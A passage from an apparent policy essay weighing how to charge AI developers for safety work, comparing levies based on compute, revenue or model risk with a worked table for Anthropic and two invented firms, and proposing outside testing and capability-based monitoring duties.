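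Some duties are cheap enough for developers of any size. Incident reporting costs a company nothing in a year without incidents, and Illinois and New York already require it regardless of a developer's revenue. Governments could also pay to test small developers' models, so that testing depends on a model's danger rather than its developer's budget. A public evaluator can reuse tests across many models. Johannes Bauer, a former chief economist at the US Federal Communications Commission, told the same panel as Frazier that the country needs a permanent body to assess AI systematically, like the Office of Technology Assessment that Congress defunded in 1995.

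### Compute, revenue or risk

A regulator could tie required spending on safety to a developer's compute, its revenue or the danger of its models. The effects differ a lot, as in the example of a 1% charge on three companies. One is Anthropic, whose figures are approximate and include the $35 billion in revenue that thezvi reported for the year to September 2026. The other two are invented.

| Company | R&D compute a year | Revenue a year | 1% of compute | 1% of revenue |
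|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $12 billion | $35 billion | $120 million | $350 million |
| Start-up making one very large run | $500 million | $20 million | $5 million | $0.2 million |
| Small firm adapting an open model | $2 million | $5 million | $20,000 | $50,000 |

Compute is a better basis than revenue for charging the start-up, which would pay almost nothing under a revenue charge. But a charge on compute favours developers with efficient algorithms, just as a compute threshold does. If the rule instead required companies to use a share of their compute for safety, they could also meet it by relabelling ordinary training as safety work.

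Revenue is easy to check for listed companies, and it suits costs such as monitoring because it follows how widely people use a model. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, called at the panel for a tax on tokens, which would also grow with use. The tax would fall as heavily on a model used for homework as on one used for hacking, unless the rate depended on what the model can do.

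Tying spending to risk makes the most sense in principle, but nobody can calculate how much spending a given risk calls for. The Future of Life Institute looked at nine companies and found no public plan that sets numerical limits on the chance that safeguards fail. Tests of a model's abilities are a workable substitute, and OpenAI already uses them to decide when to pay for monitoring. It requires monitoring for models at or above the level of its Sol model, and it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools after finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

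A sensible policy would charge companies according to their size and assign duties according to their models' capabilities. Each company would pay the larger of a charge on compute and a charge on revenue, so a start-up with little revenue but one giant training run couldn't avoid paying. At 1%, Anthropic alone would pay $350 million a year, more than 20 times the upper end of Google DeepMind's yearly safety fund. The money would fund outside testing and researchers' access. Developers would have to monitor more capable models more closely.
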